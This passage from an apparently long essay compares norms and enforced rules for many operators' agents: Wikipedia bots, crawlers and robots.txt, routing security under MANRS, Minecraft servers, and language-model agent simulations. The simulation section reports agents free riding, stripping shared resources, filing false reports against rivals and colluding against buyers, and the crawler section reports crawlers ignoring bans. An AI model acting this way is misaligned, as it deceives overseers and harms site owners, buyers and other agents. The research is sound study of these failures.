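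The Wikimedia Foundation told Wilson that each community decides which bots to allow. But one edition's decision can affect others. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine-language editions, told Phiddian that Lsjbot set off a "race to the bottom" in which editions valued quantity over quality. The Tagalog edition grew to about 80,000 articles, and its editors have since cut it by half so that they can maintain the rest. Each edition could follow its own norms and still compete wastefully over size, and so could separate communities of operators that share a server.

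Editors of the English Wikipedia chose stricter limits. Anyone creating pages on a large scale needs approval from the Bot Approvals Group, and in one discussion editors suggested that "large scale" could mean more than 25 or 50 pages. Since 2022 most mass-created articles have also needed an independent source that covers the subject in some depth. In 2026 editors restricted text from language models, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

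Lsjbot's history supports Yasseri's general idea that similar technology can have different outcomes in different communities. But the communities differed in whether editors wanted a bot's articles, which provides little evidence about whether editors' norms help two bots work together.

### What the procedure costs

Approval takes time, though the best-documented cases were quick. HagermanBot waited about a day and Addbot less than two. Neither case is typical enough to show how long most operators wait, since Shoreland had made 31 earlier requests for Addbot and HagermanBot's task seemed trivial. Quick approval can also postpone debate. One person approved HagermanBot, and the community then argued about it while it was already running.

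Most of the burden falls on volunteers. At 250 words a minute, reading the whole Mathbot debate takes 70 minutes, so 30 people reading it all would spend 35 hours before writing anything. That may have been time well spent on a dispute that set several groups of editors against one another. Debating every misplaced link at that length would be absurd, and volunteers could not keep up if thousands of unfamiliar agents arrived each day.

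The procedure also depends on operators remaining active. The English edition withdraws a bot's authorisation if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. This rule doesn't cover a bot that keeps editing after its operator has left, so the operator's absence doesn't matter until someone notices a fault, writes to the operator and gets no answer. An administrator can then block the bot, but other people may be unable to repair it, because the policy encourages but does not require operators to publish their code.

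Approved bots sometimes harm people who had no part in approving them. Bots that remove vandalism also revert some newcomers' first contributions, which Geiger and Halfaker note that researchers have raised as an unintended effect. Some newcomers don't know whether they are dealing with a person or a program. The English Wikipedia's policy bans bots from making unsupervised judgements but exempts anti-vandalism bots if the community accepts their error rate. Suppose such a bot reverts 2,000 edits a day and is wrong about 1% of them. Experienced editors may accept 20 bad reverts for 1,980 good ones, but the 20 people affected probably had no part in that decision, and some may never edit again.

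## Studies of web crawlers, internet routing and game servers

People who run Wikipedia bots apply for permission, answer complaints under their own names and can lose access. In three other systems, many operators also run similar software, but face fewer of these checks. People who run web crawlers may never contact the owners of the sites they crawl, independently run networks carry one another's internet traffic, and thousands of amateurs each run a separate world of the same video game.

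### A request that crawlers may ignore

Since 1994, website owners have been able to use a text file called robots.txt, placed at the top level of the site, to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. A crawler should fetch this file first and follow the instructions addressed to it by name or, if there are none, the general instructions marked with an asterisk. For example, an owner might let Google's crawler read everything but ask all others to avoid one folder and wait 30 seconds between pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022 that left out the waiting time.

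In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, the robots.txt instruction "crawlers must not open this folder" is a norm rather than a rule, because the file contains no "or else", meaning a penalty for disobeying. The distinction may be less clear in court. *Is Misinformation More Open?*, a 2025 study of robots.txt, cites a legal argument that ignoring the file may have legal as well as ethical consequences.

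A waiting time limits how fast each crawler fetches pages, but not how many pages all the crawlers fetch together. 130 crawlers that observe a 30-second wait can still fetch 260 pages a minute, so the site's owner has to ask for longer waits as more crawlers arrive.

### What happened when one site changed its request

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how crawlers responded to four versions of robots.txt on one busy university website, each used for two weeks in early 2025. The first had almost no restrictions, the second asked for a 30-second wait, the third allowed only one section of the site, and the fourth banned crawlers from every page. Eight crawlers, including Google's, were exempt from the last two restrictions.

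Kim and colleagues measured waiting as the share of gaps between requests that were at least 30 seconds long. Under the ban, they measured the share of requests for robots.txt, which crawlers may always read. The table gives averages for some types of crawler, weighted by the number of requests.

| Type of crawler | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one section | Obeyed the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
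| Search-ranking analysis for marketers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants fetching pages for users | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Collecting data for AI models | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Browsers run by software, without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Across all types of crawler, average compliance was 62% with the request to wait 30 seconds between visits, 31% with the limit to a single section and 26% with the ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter requests. But many crawlers were already waiting 30 seconds before they were asked to, so the 62% is weak evidence of obedience. The study also measured gaps separately for each internet address and counted an address that made only one request as compliant. A crawler that fetched 1,000 pages at once from 1,000 addresses would have had a perfect score.

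The ban is a better test, and crawlers' responses to it varied widely. Kim and colleagues list 28 crawlers and whether their operators promise to respect robots.txt. The 18 with a promise averaged 63% compliance with the ban, and 11 of them obeyed it in at least 90% of their requests. The other ten averaged 7%, and none exceeded 38%. Five of those ten are general-purpose programming tools that anyone can run, so no single operator can make a promise or be blamed for breaking one.

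Apple and BrightEdge had promised to comply, but Apple's crawler obeyed the ban in only 4% of its requests and BrightEdge's never did. Three other crawlers whose operators had made promises also never complied. They make previews of links that people share, which their operators may not regard as crawling. The companies that make promises may also be those that already intended to comply, in which case the promise itself changes nothing.

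The experiment still comes closer than the Wikipedia records to the test that Yasseri's claim requires. The host changed only what it asked of crawlers, and crawlers such as Amazon's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's changed their behaviour. Because the experiment used one site and tried the versions one after another, something else could have changed in the same weeks. But it seems unlikely that several companies' crawlers stopped reading pages when a ban appeared by coincidence.

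A norm can affect an agent that has no opinion about it. If a programmer writes code that reads and follows robots.txt, the crawler obeys each owner's requests without further human attention. If the programmer leaves that step out, the file has no effect on the crawler. During the ban, 15 of the 47 crawlers that visited never opened the file. Others may open it too rarely to pick up a change. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week.

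### When crawlers overload the host

Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, report that bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has risen by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. The Foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, so those pages take few resources to deliver. But crawlers also request obscure pages, which the main data centres have to supply.

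Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, so they generate about 3.4 times as much of that traffic per page view as people do.

Some crawlers ignore robots.txt, evade rate limits or pretend to be someone else's crawler. Petrillo and Müller also describe problems that arise without bad intentions. In a large company, several teams may collect the same pages without knowing about one another, and newer companies may not realise what their crawling costs. A message could help in both cases, as it did with Mathbot, but it would do little about a company that knows the cost and prefers to let the Foundation pay.

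### Identifying and charging crawlers

A crawler identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can copy, so a website owner who trusts Google's crawler may let in an impostor. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on a remedy. An operator publishes a public key, and its crawler signs each request with the matching private key, so a website can check who sent it. This would prevent impersonation, but operators who want to stay anonymous can leave their requests unsigned. Signatures therefore help most if websites refuse or slow down unsigned requests, which could also shut out honest small operators.

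A second IETF group has been working on a common vocabulary for preferences. With it, a site owner could, for example, let search engines list a page but ask AI companies not to train models on it. Such a preference is also a norm. According to a study cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, few sites have adopted existing signals of this kind, such as NoAI, though the major AI crawlers generally respect the older robots.txt.

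Charging for access relies less on goodwill. The Wikimedia Foundation sells a service designed for heavy users and plans different levels of access with limits it can enforce. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each request.

In the example of five operators and one server, charging *t* per request lowers a selfish operator's best rate from (120 − *Y*)/2 to (120 − *Y* − *t*)/2, where *Y* is the total rate of the other four. If all five are selfish and choose the same rate, that rate is (120 − *t*)/6. A charge of 48 lowers it to 12, the best rate for the group, without any norm among the operators.

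The operators would not welcome it, though. Each would earn 720 and pay 576, leaving 144, compared with 400 when everyone was selfish and crawling was free. The host would collect 2,880. That may be fair, since the host pays for the server, but it gives operators a strong reason to disguise their crawlers as human readers.

### How one network can harm another

The internet consists of more than 70,000 networks, run by phone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on to theirs. The system that carries these announcements has no built-in way to check them, so a network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can draw in traffic meant for the owner. *Understanding Route Origin Validation (ROV) Deployment in the Real World* (Qin, Chen and colleagues,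 2024) describes a case in October 2021 in which one network announced 3,786 blocks that conflicted with the announcements of 972 others in 42 countries.

There are two main defences. A network can publish a signed record of who may announce its addresses, and other networks can filter out announcements that contradict such records. Publishing a record protects the owner of the addresses if others filter. Filtering is much closer to a social dilemma, because it mostly protects others, takes work, and can anger a paying customer whose faulty announcement is dropped.

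In 2014 a group of network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, or MANRS. Its members agree to check their customers' route announcements, register their own and keep their contact details current. MANRS also encourages them to block traffic with forged sender addresses. These norms are partly rules, because under MANRS's *Network Operator Actions* (2021) an elected advisory group can suspend a member and, if the member does not fix the problem within six months, remove it for at least a year. In practice enforcement was mild. According to *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022), members received private monthly reports, while the public saw only aggregate figures.

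### Members and non-members

Du and colleagues compared members with other networks of similar size in May 2022. They classed networks with at most two customer networks as small and those with more than 180 as large.

| Size | Members: all own routes valid | Others: all own routes valid | Members: passed on no invalid routes | Others: passed on no invalid routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 61% | 25% | 99% | 99% |
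| Medium | 41% | 24% | 91% | 92% |
| Large | 13% | 6% | 46% | 36% |

A route is valid here if it matches a signed record and invalid if it contradicts one. Members were much more likely to have registered all their own routes, but hardly more likely to keep other networks' invalid routes from spreading. The exception was large networks, but only 24 of them were members, so the difference could easily be chance. Small networks rarely see an invalid route, so their 99% was easy to achieve.

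Members did better on a broader measure, for which Du and colleagues estimated whether each route travelled more through members than through other networks. This was true of 34% of valid routes but only 14% of invalid ones, which suggests that members as a group stop more bad announcements than other networks do. Even so, none of the 24 large members fully met the requirement to check their customers' routes.

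MANRS members were also ahead on registration in later figures. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that signed records covered just over half of all IPv4 routes in May 2024, compared with 71% for members. Members' record on forged or impossible sender addresses is less impressive. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found 6,922 networks carrying packets with sender addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Of these networks, 359 belonged to MANRS, and 124 of those were already known not to follow its recommendation on forged addresses. The count does not show that members are worse, because they carry more of other people's traffic than a typical network does.

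### Does joining make networks more careful?

Networks that join MANRS may already have been careful. MANRS admits only networks that meet its standards and have not announced anyone else's addresses without permission in the previous three months. New members would therefore differ from other networks the day after joining, even if membership had no effect.

Figures from the study by Du and colleagues also suggest selection. MANRS accepts registration either in an older, less reliable database or through newer signed records. Members met this requirement for 97.6% of their address space, and other networks for 87.2%. The gap was much wider for signed records, at 58.2% and 30.2%, although members did not have to use them. Keen networks may both join MANRS and adopt new security measures early, but members may also encourage one another to do more than the rules require.

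Some organisations had enrolled only some of their networks in MANRS. Du and colleagues examined several of these organisations and found that most of their unenrolled networks fully met the standard. At one content company, 11 of the 12 unenrolled networks did. Good habits within the organisation explain this better than membership obligations do, although staff could have learned those habits through MANRS and applied them everywhere.

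The average among members can also improve when new members join, even if no network changes what it does. Registration among members rose sharply after 2020, largely because MANRS opened a programme for cloud companies and Amazon and Cloudflare joined.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by following each network before and after it joined and comparing it with similar networks that joined later. Brazil would be a good place to start because a campaign by the country's internet registry brought in many small networks in 2020. Some of them probably joined because someone asked them to rather than because they were unusually careful, and researchers could compare them with networks the campaign had not yet reached.

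Internet Society's *Recap* (2025) reports that routing incidents fell by 53% and the number of participants rose by 19.6% over the previous two years, but it gives no figures for incidents among non-members, so it can't show whether the programme caused the fall. By June 2026 there were more than 1,300 participants. Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026) adds that monthly growth had flattened. It also reports that participants who answered a survey wanted stronger auditing rather than higher standards, so they seem to doubt that goodwill is enough.

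### Telling operators what others do

Qin and colleagues ran an experiment on norms in which they randomly divided 1,012 networks that had passed on invalid routes into seven groups. One group received no message. The others received an email in July 2022 that explained the problem and suggested filtering, and some versions added a nudge. The social-norms version said that about 35% of network operators had adopted filtering and that most MANRS members had promised to filter routes. The researchers tracked which networks began filtering over the next 55 days.

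| Message | Networks | Began to filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 8.0% |
| Explanation only | 139 | 10.8% |
| Explanation and what other networks do | 136 | 3.7% |
| Explanation and MANRS's recommendation | 134 | 9.7% |
| Explanation and a reminder a month later | 139 | 9.4% |
| Explanation and a questionnaire | 132 | 10.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the effect of writing in the operator's own language. With so few networks in each group, the study could have missed a useful effect. The social-norms message did worst, perhaps by chance. But saying that 35% of operators filter also implies that 65% do not, which on Bicchieri's account of norms may have given operators a reason to wait.

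A later survey weakly supports that reading. Of the 82 operators who replied, 8.5% were unwilling to filter yet because they thought it would be fully effective only once most networks did it. Lack of time (43.9%) and customers who did not want their announcements dropped (23.2%) were more common obstacles, and a norm would have to overcome both.

The MANRS norm may also promote the less effective kind of filtering. It asks networks to filter the routes their customers send them, but in simulations by Qin and colleagues, filtering the routes from a network's own provider stopped more false routes and avoided the conflict with customers. More of the surveyed operators filtered or meant to filter all their customers' routes (63.4%) than all their providers' routes (45.1%), and Qin and colleagues think this may be due to MANRS's influence.

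MANRS has been trying to strengthen the business case. Robachevsky (2022), in *Call for Working Group Participation*, proposed a higher tier with stricter audits, in the hope that customers would demand it from their providers. That demand would give providers a reason to filter, although customers also give them a reason not to.

### Rules on Minecraft servers

Minecraft is a video game in which players build in a shared virtual world. Anyone can run a server for it and set that server's rules. Frey and Sumner, in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2019), contacted 370,000 servers several times a day from November 2014 to November 2016. After they excluded servers that were disconnected, lasted less than a month, did not report their rules in full or were professionally run, 5,216 remained.

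The researchers measured rules by counting plugins, small programs that an administrator can add to the game. One lets players lock their belongings away from thieves, another records every change so that others can see who caused any damage, and a third limits the size of the world to save disk space. The researchers sorted plugins by how they worked, such as by helping players trade or giving the administrator more power. They also sorted them by the problem they addressed: bad behaviour, the computer's limited capacity or resources inside the game.

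They measured success by the size of a server's core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. They judged that size relative to the maximum number of players the administrator allowed, so a core group of four counted as a success on a server that allowed four players but a failure on one that allowed a hundred. Success was rare. Only 35% of administrators attracted a core group of more than just themselves, and fewer than 5% attracted one of more than four players.

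Administrators of larger servers dealt with more kinds of problem and used more plugins, including more that managed bad behaviour, saved computing capacity or gave administrators extra powers. Across servers of all sizes, the number of plugins was not clearly related to the size of the core group, but the relationship became positive as the server's intended size grew. The same was true of plugins that saved computing capacity. This would make sense if informal sharing works for a few friends but not for a hundred strangers.

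Frey and Sumner also argue that communities benefit from a strong administrator, since players who dislike one can easily move elsewhere. This is surprising given Ostrom's principle of collective choice, and the evidence for it is weak. Plugins that empowered the administrator were more common on larger servers but were not significantly linked to success. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, large servers with more types of rule did slightly worse when all the measures were considered together, possibly because the measures overlap.

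The study is observational, so successful servers may attract administrators willing to install more plugins, or a charismatic administrator may account for both the plugins and the success. Frey and Sumner acknowledge these possibilities but still favour the view that plugins help servers succeed, because a server that cannot control vandalism or congestion should soon lose its players.

The study's more basic limit as evidence about norms is that it did not measure what players expected of one another. A plugin that makes theft impossible is infrastructure in Ostrom's sense rather than a norm, because players cannot break it. The players are also people, not AI agents. The results support the view that the same software can have different outcomes under different governance, but they do not show that norms cause the difference.

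### Which differences fit the outcomes

| | Crawlers | Networks | Minecraft servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying who is responsible | Easy only if the crawler is honest about its name | Usually possible, through a registered number | Players keep the same identity on every server |
| Repeated contact | Many visits, but little contact between people | Constant, often under a contract | Core players return every week |
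| Penalties | Blocks, which a new name or address can evade | Suspension from MANRS, or other networks dropping bad routes | Bans by the administrator |
| Commercial pressure | Strong, towards collecting more | Customers may object to filtering | Weak, since amateurs run these servers |
| Outcome | Wide differences between operators | Good registration by members, patchy filtering | Most fail, and larger ones do better with more rules |

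Repeated contact explains little of the cooperation in these studies, because neighbouring networks deal with each other constantly and still pass on invalid routes. Being identifiable seems to help, since the anonymous programming tools almost never obeyed the university's ban, but it is not enough. Apple's crawler identified itself but kept crawling, and large, well-known networks fail to check their customers' routes. The effect of penalties is harder to judge because none of these studies varied them or recorded how often anyone imposed them.

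The burden of complying fits the outcomes better than differences in norms do. MANRS members share one set of norms, so a difference in norms between communities cannot explain why they do better at registering their own routes, which protects them, than at filtering, which mainly protects others and can upset customers. Crawlers similarly obeyed the request to slow down more often than the ban, and many of them lost nothing by slowing down.

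Costs do not fully explain which crawlers obey robots.txt. OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and ByteDance's Bytespider, which all collect data for AI models, visited the same university site during the ban. GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed it completely, while Bytespider obeyed in about 3% of its requests. The site gave all three the same instruction and threatened none of them with a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike ByteDance, had promised to respect robots.txt. The difference came from the operators, though fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may have mattered as much as a sense of obligation to the people who run websites.

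## Simulations with language-model agents

OpenAI's and ByteDance's crawlers responded very differently to the same ban, but nobody can rerun those two weeks with the companies' software swapped or with a fine for disobedience. In a simulation, researchers can give several copies of a language model a shared resource or a market, then run the same situation again with a different rule or model. If only the rule changes and enough runs turn out better, they can attribute the improvement to the rule.

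These simulations have no operators. Instead, the researchers give each agent its goal in a prompt, which stands in for what an operator would have wanted.

### A lake and a giving game

The best-known of these simulations is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. A run lasts at most 12 months.

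The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, they leave 40 tons, which double to 80. If each takes 12 again, they leave 20, which double to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best and kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Most of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Talking helped, as it had in the experiments with people, and the better models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk.

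The researchers also changed the agents' prompts, which is closer to changing an operator's norms. In one test they told every agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. This resembles a norm of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. But the added sentence also gave the agents the sustainable catch, which weaker models had trouble calculating, so the gain may have come from having that number rather than from the norm.

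In another test, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. All five agents ran on the same model, so the drop came from the newcomer's instructions.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, compared three models in a giving game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs. One agent in each pair may give units to the other, which receives double the amount. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can gain from its generosity only if others hear of it. For this reason, donors see what the recipient gave last time and what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before. After 12 rounds the richest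 half survive, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, those on GPT-4o became less so, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. The researchers then let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than before. Gemini agents did it in 14.3% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

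Cooperation took off in three of the five Claude runs, where the first generation had given away 50%, 53% and 54% of their units on average, and failed in the other two, where it had given 44% and 47%. All five runs used the same model and rules, so they differed only in the strategies the first agents happened to write and in later chance events. This is about as close as these simulations come to comparing two communities with different norms, although five runs can't establish where the threshold lies.

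Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that Claude writes more generous strategies whenever it revises one, regardless of which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem with a comparison condition in which agents' success doesn't affect which strategies continue.

### Reasoning models and sanctions

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them cooperate more. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. Each pot grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally.

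In a full group of seven, a contributor gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it puts in, so an agent that contributes all 20 of its tokens loses 15.4. A punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so six punishments are enough to make free riding worse than contributing all 20. A reward costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1, so it takes 16 rewards to make up for the contributor's loss.

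| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

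In the experiment that inspired this one, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Every model preferred rewards, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards are a weaker deterrent than punishment, so the cooperative models probably needed little deterrence.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards free riding. The written explanations of o1-mini support this, since they often describe contributing nothing as the most profitable choice. But all the reasoning models came from one company, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned at greater length. Its contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 in a single run at high effort. Models may differ more in which arguments they accept than in how much they reason.

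### What newer models do

The division is less clear among more recent models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in four social dilemmas. When the agents met only once and nothing else linked them, all six models always chose the selfish option, whether or not they reasoned.

The researchers then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Contracts worked very well. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If both players sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

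Letting players hand over their decisions to a mediator worked about as well as contracts. Repeated play worked with a fixed partner but lost much of its effect when partners changed, even though players could see a new partner's record. This is a problem for hosts on the open web, where an agent may never deal with the same site twice. The models mostly justified their cooperation by self-interest, so it is not evidence that they had adopted a norm.

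Some models cooperate without a manager or communication. For a contribution game under these conditions, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 100% for Claude, 96% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. Claude's agents contributed only 10 of their 20 tokens on average, so their 100% rate does not mean they contributed all they could.

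The newest models still struggle to share a resource. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed teams of five identical agents in an orchard where picked apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. An apple's value and regrowth rate depend on its colour and ripeness, in ways the agents have to discover. Each team had five attempts at the same orchard and could keep notes from one attempt to the next. All eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, eventually stripped the orchard bare.

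Guo and colleagues did not let agents communicate, and the agents had to learn how the orchard worked while they competed for it, so the results don't show that Claude Opus 5.5 is worse at sharing than GPT-4o was in 2024. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored higher than the other models. But even the strongest model described the dilemma correctly in its notes and then depleted the orchard or let others exploit it.

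Skill at the relevant arithmetic seems to be necessary for restraint but not sufficient. In GovSim, models that did better on tests of this arithmetic sustained the fish stock longer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies a similar game with unequal power, found that several models scored almost perfectly on such tests and still used up the shared resource early.

In some settings, a few cooperative agents can make up for the others. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports that cooperation fell from round to round in groups without committed cooperators, held steady when the researchers made 10% of the agents cooperators, and rose when they made 20% cooperators. Guo and colleagues also mixed different models in one team. In a game where somebody has to clean a river before anyone can eat, one cooperative agent kept the river clean to its own disadvantage. In the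 orchard game, a cooperative agent could not prevent depletion. Other agents can take the apples it leaves on the tree, so restraint there is easier to exploit than hard work at the river.

### Agents that report one another

A host that can't watch every agent may ask agents to report violations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when some agents are dishonest. They built three competitive environments: marketing agents competing for votes on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. The prompts set out standards based on real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Because a violation could lead to removal, these standards were rules in Ostrom's sense, although Ye and Steinhardt call them norms.

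Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad. The researchers made agents bad either by fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments, or by telling it in the prompt to win at all costs. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds.

Under the simplest mechanism, which was tested first, any report removed the accused agent at once. The agents trained on bad advice broke the standards more often and filed false reports against competitors, which nobody had trained them to do. In the marketing and chatbot environments, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

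Among the fishing companies, the same bad agents mostly told the truth. A false report removes a rival in any of the three environments, but a fishing company gains most by removing whoever is overfishing the lake. Because honest reporting there served the reporter's own interest, a host could not infer from accurate reports that the reporting agents were honest. Aggressive prompts were enough to disrupt this pattern. Bad agents given such prompts accused others so freely that most fishing companies were gone within three rounds.

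Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. This helped, but a liar whose report failed the check could file another. Removing agents whose reports failed stopped this, but it could also remove good agents that had made a mistake.

Their best mechanism gives every agent a reliability score. Let *v* be the number of an agent's reports that the checker confirmed and *f* the number it rejected. In the simplest version, the score is

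(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent has a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the checker looks at the case only when that total reaches 2/3. So one report from a newcomer is enough to start a check, while less reliable agents have to file several.

Agents can easily exploit this version. If an agent files true and false reports in equal numbers, its score falls towards 1/2 but never below it, so two of its reports will always start a check. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report count more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second counts as 6 and the third as 9. The table is for an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports, and its middle column shows a version in which every false report counts as 3.

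| True and false reports | Equal weight | Every false report counts as 3 | Each false report counts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 of each | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

By the last row, the agent needs ten reports to start a check under the escalating version. An honest agent with nine true reports and one mistake scores 11/15, or 0.73, and can still start a check alone. But a newcomer whose first report is mistaken drops to 1/3 and needs six confirmed reports to return to its starting score.

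With this mechanism, Ye and Steinhardt could remove the same share of bad agents as with automatic removal while removing half as many good ones. The next table compares the mechanisms when the bad agents were the ones trained on bad advice. The score measures how well a mechanism separates bad agents from good ones, and removing agents at random would score 1.

| What follows a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
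|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Removal if the check confirms it | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| As above, and removal of the reporter if not | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score, equal weight | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, each false report counts more | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing mistaken reporters made the chatbot market perform worse than chance. The escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, though no mechanism ranked first in all of them.

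As with graduated sanctions, the score's penalty for false reporting is mild for a first offence and severe for a tenth. But an agent that breaks the standards themselves is excluded after one confirmed report.

This mechanism would also be weaker if agents could easily register new names, because an agent whose score had fallen to 0.07 could start again at 0.67. Ye and Steinhardt used fixed populations, so their results apply better to a platform that verifies operators than to a public website.

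### When sellers cooperate against buyers

In the experiments so far, more cooperation benefited everyone the researchers counted. In markets, however, two sellers who stop competing are cooperating at their customers' expense. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could prevent this.

They used a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two sellers offered the same two products. The earlier study they set out to replicate, by Lin and colleagues, used a price of 100 − *Q*/2 for a product with total output *Q*. Each seller could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. These numbers determine the consequences of collusion. Buyers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

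| | Output of each product | Price | Profit of each seller | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 73.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Each seller takes one product | 60 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

If the sellers divide the market, they gain 711 in total and the buyers lose 889. A study that measured only the sellers' outcomes would count this as a great success for cooperation.

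Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. The first had no governance. In the second, each agent's prompt contained written principles that forbade collusion. In the third, a program checked the public record of output and applied a published list of penalties, which began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and included suspension from the market. Sellers that resumed competing could earn relief from penalties.

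Each run received a collusion grade from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe). The grade depended on how far each seller specialised in one product and how far one seller dominated each product, compared with what competing sellers would have done.

| | No governance | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

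The written principles made no reliable difference, but the enforced rules made a large one through frequent use, with at least one warning, fine or other measure in 81 of the 90 runs. This fits the condition for compliance in the server example with the guilt term set to zero. In the table above, dividing the market earns a seller an extra 356 per round, while a first fine of 35% would take 630 of its 1,800.

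Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their seller agents drifted into keeping prices high without any explicit way to arrange it, and unenforced warnings often failed to stop them.

The principles in the prompt were hardly a norm in the usual sense, so the results don't establish that penalties restrain AI agents and norms don't. No other agent approved or disapproved of anyone's conduct, and the same prompt told the agents to pursue profit. An operator who cared about the prohibition would probably also have checked the agent's output occasionally and rewritten the prompt.

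The grades are also an imperfect guide to how much buyers lost. In Lin and colleagues' study, sellers often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which is specialised enough for the worst grade. Total output of each product is then 85, which gives a price of 57.5. This is lower than the price under competition, so buyers would have been better off with these "colluding" sellers. Total profits did fall by 16% under the enforced rules, but fines may account for part of this.

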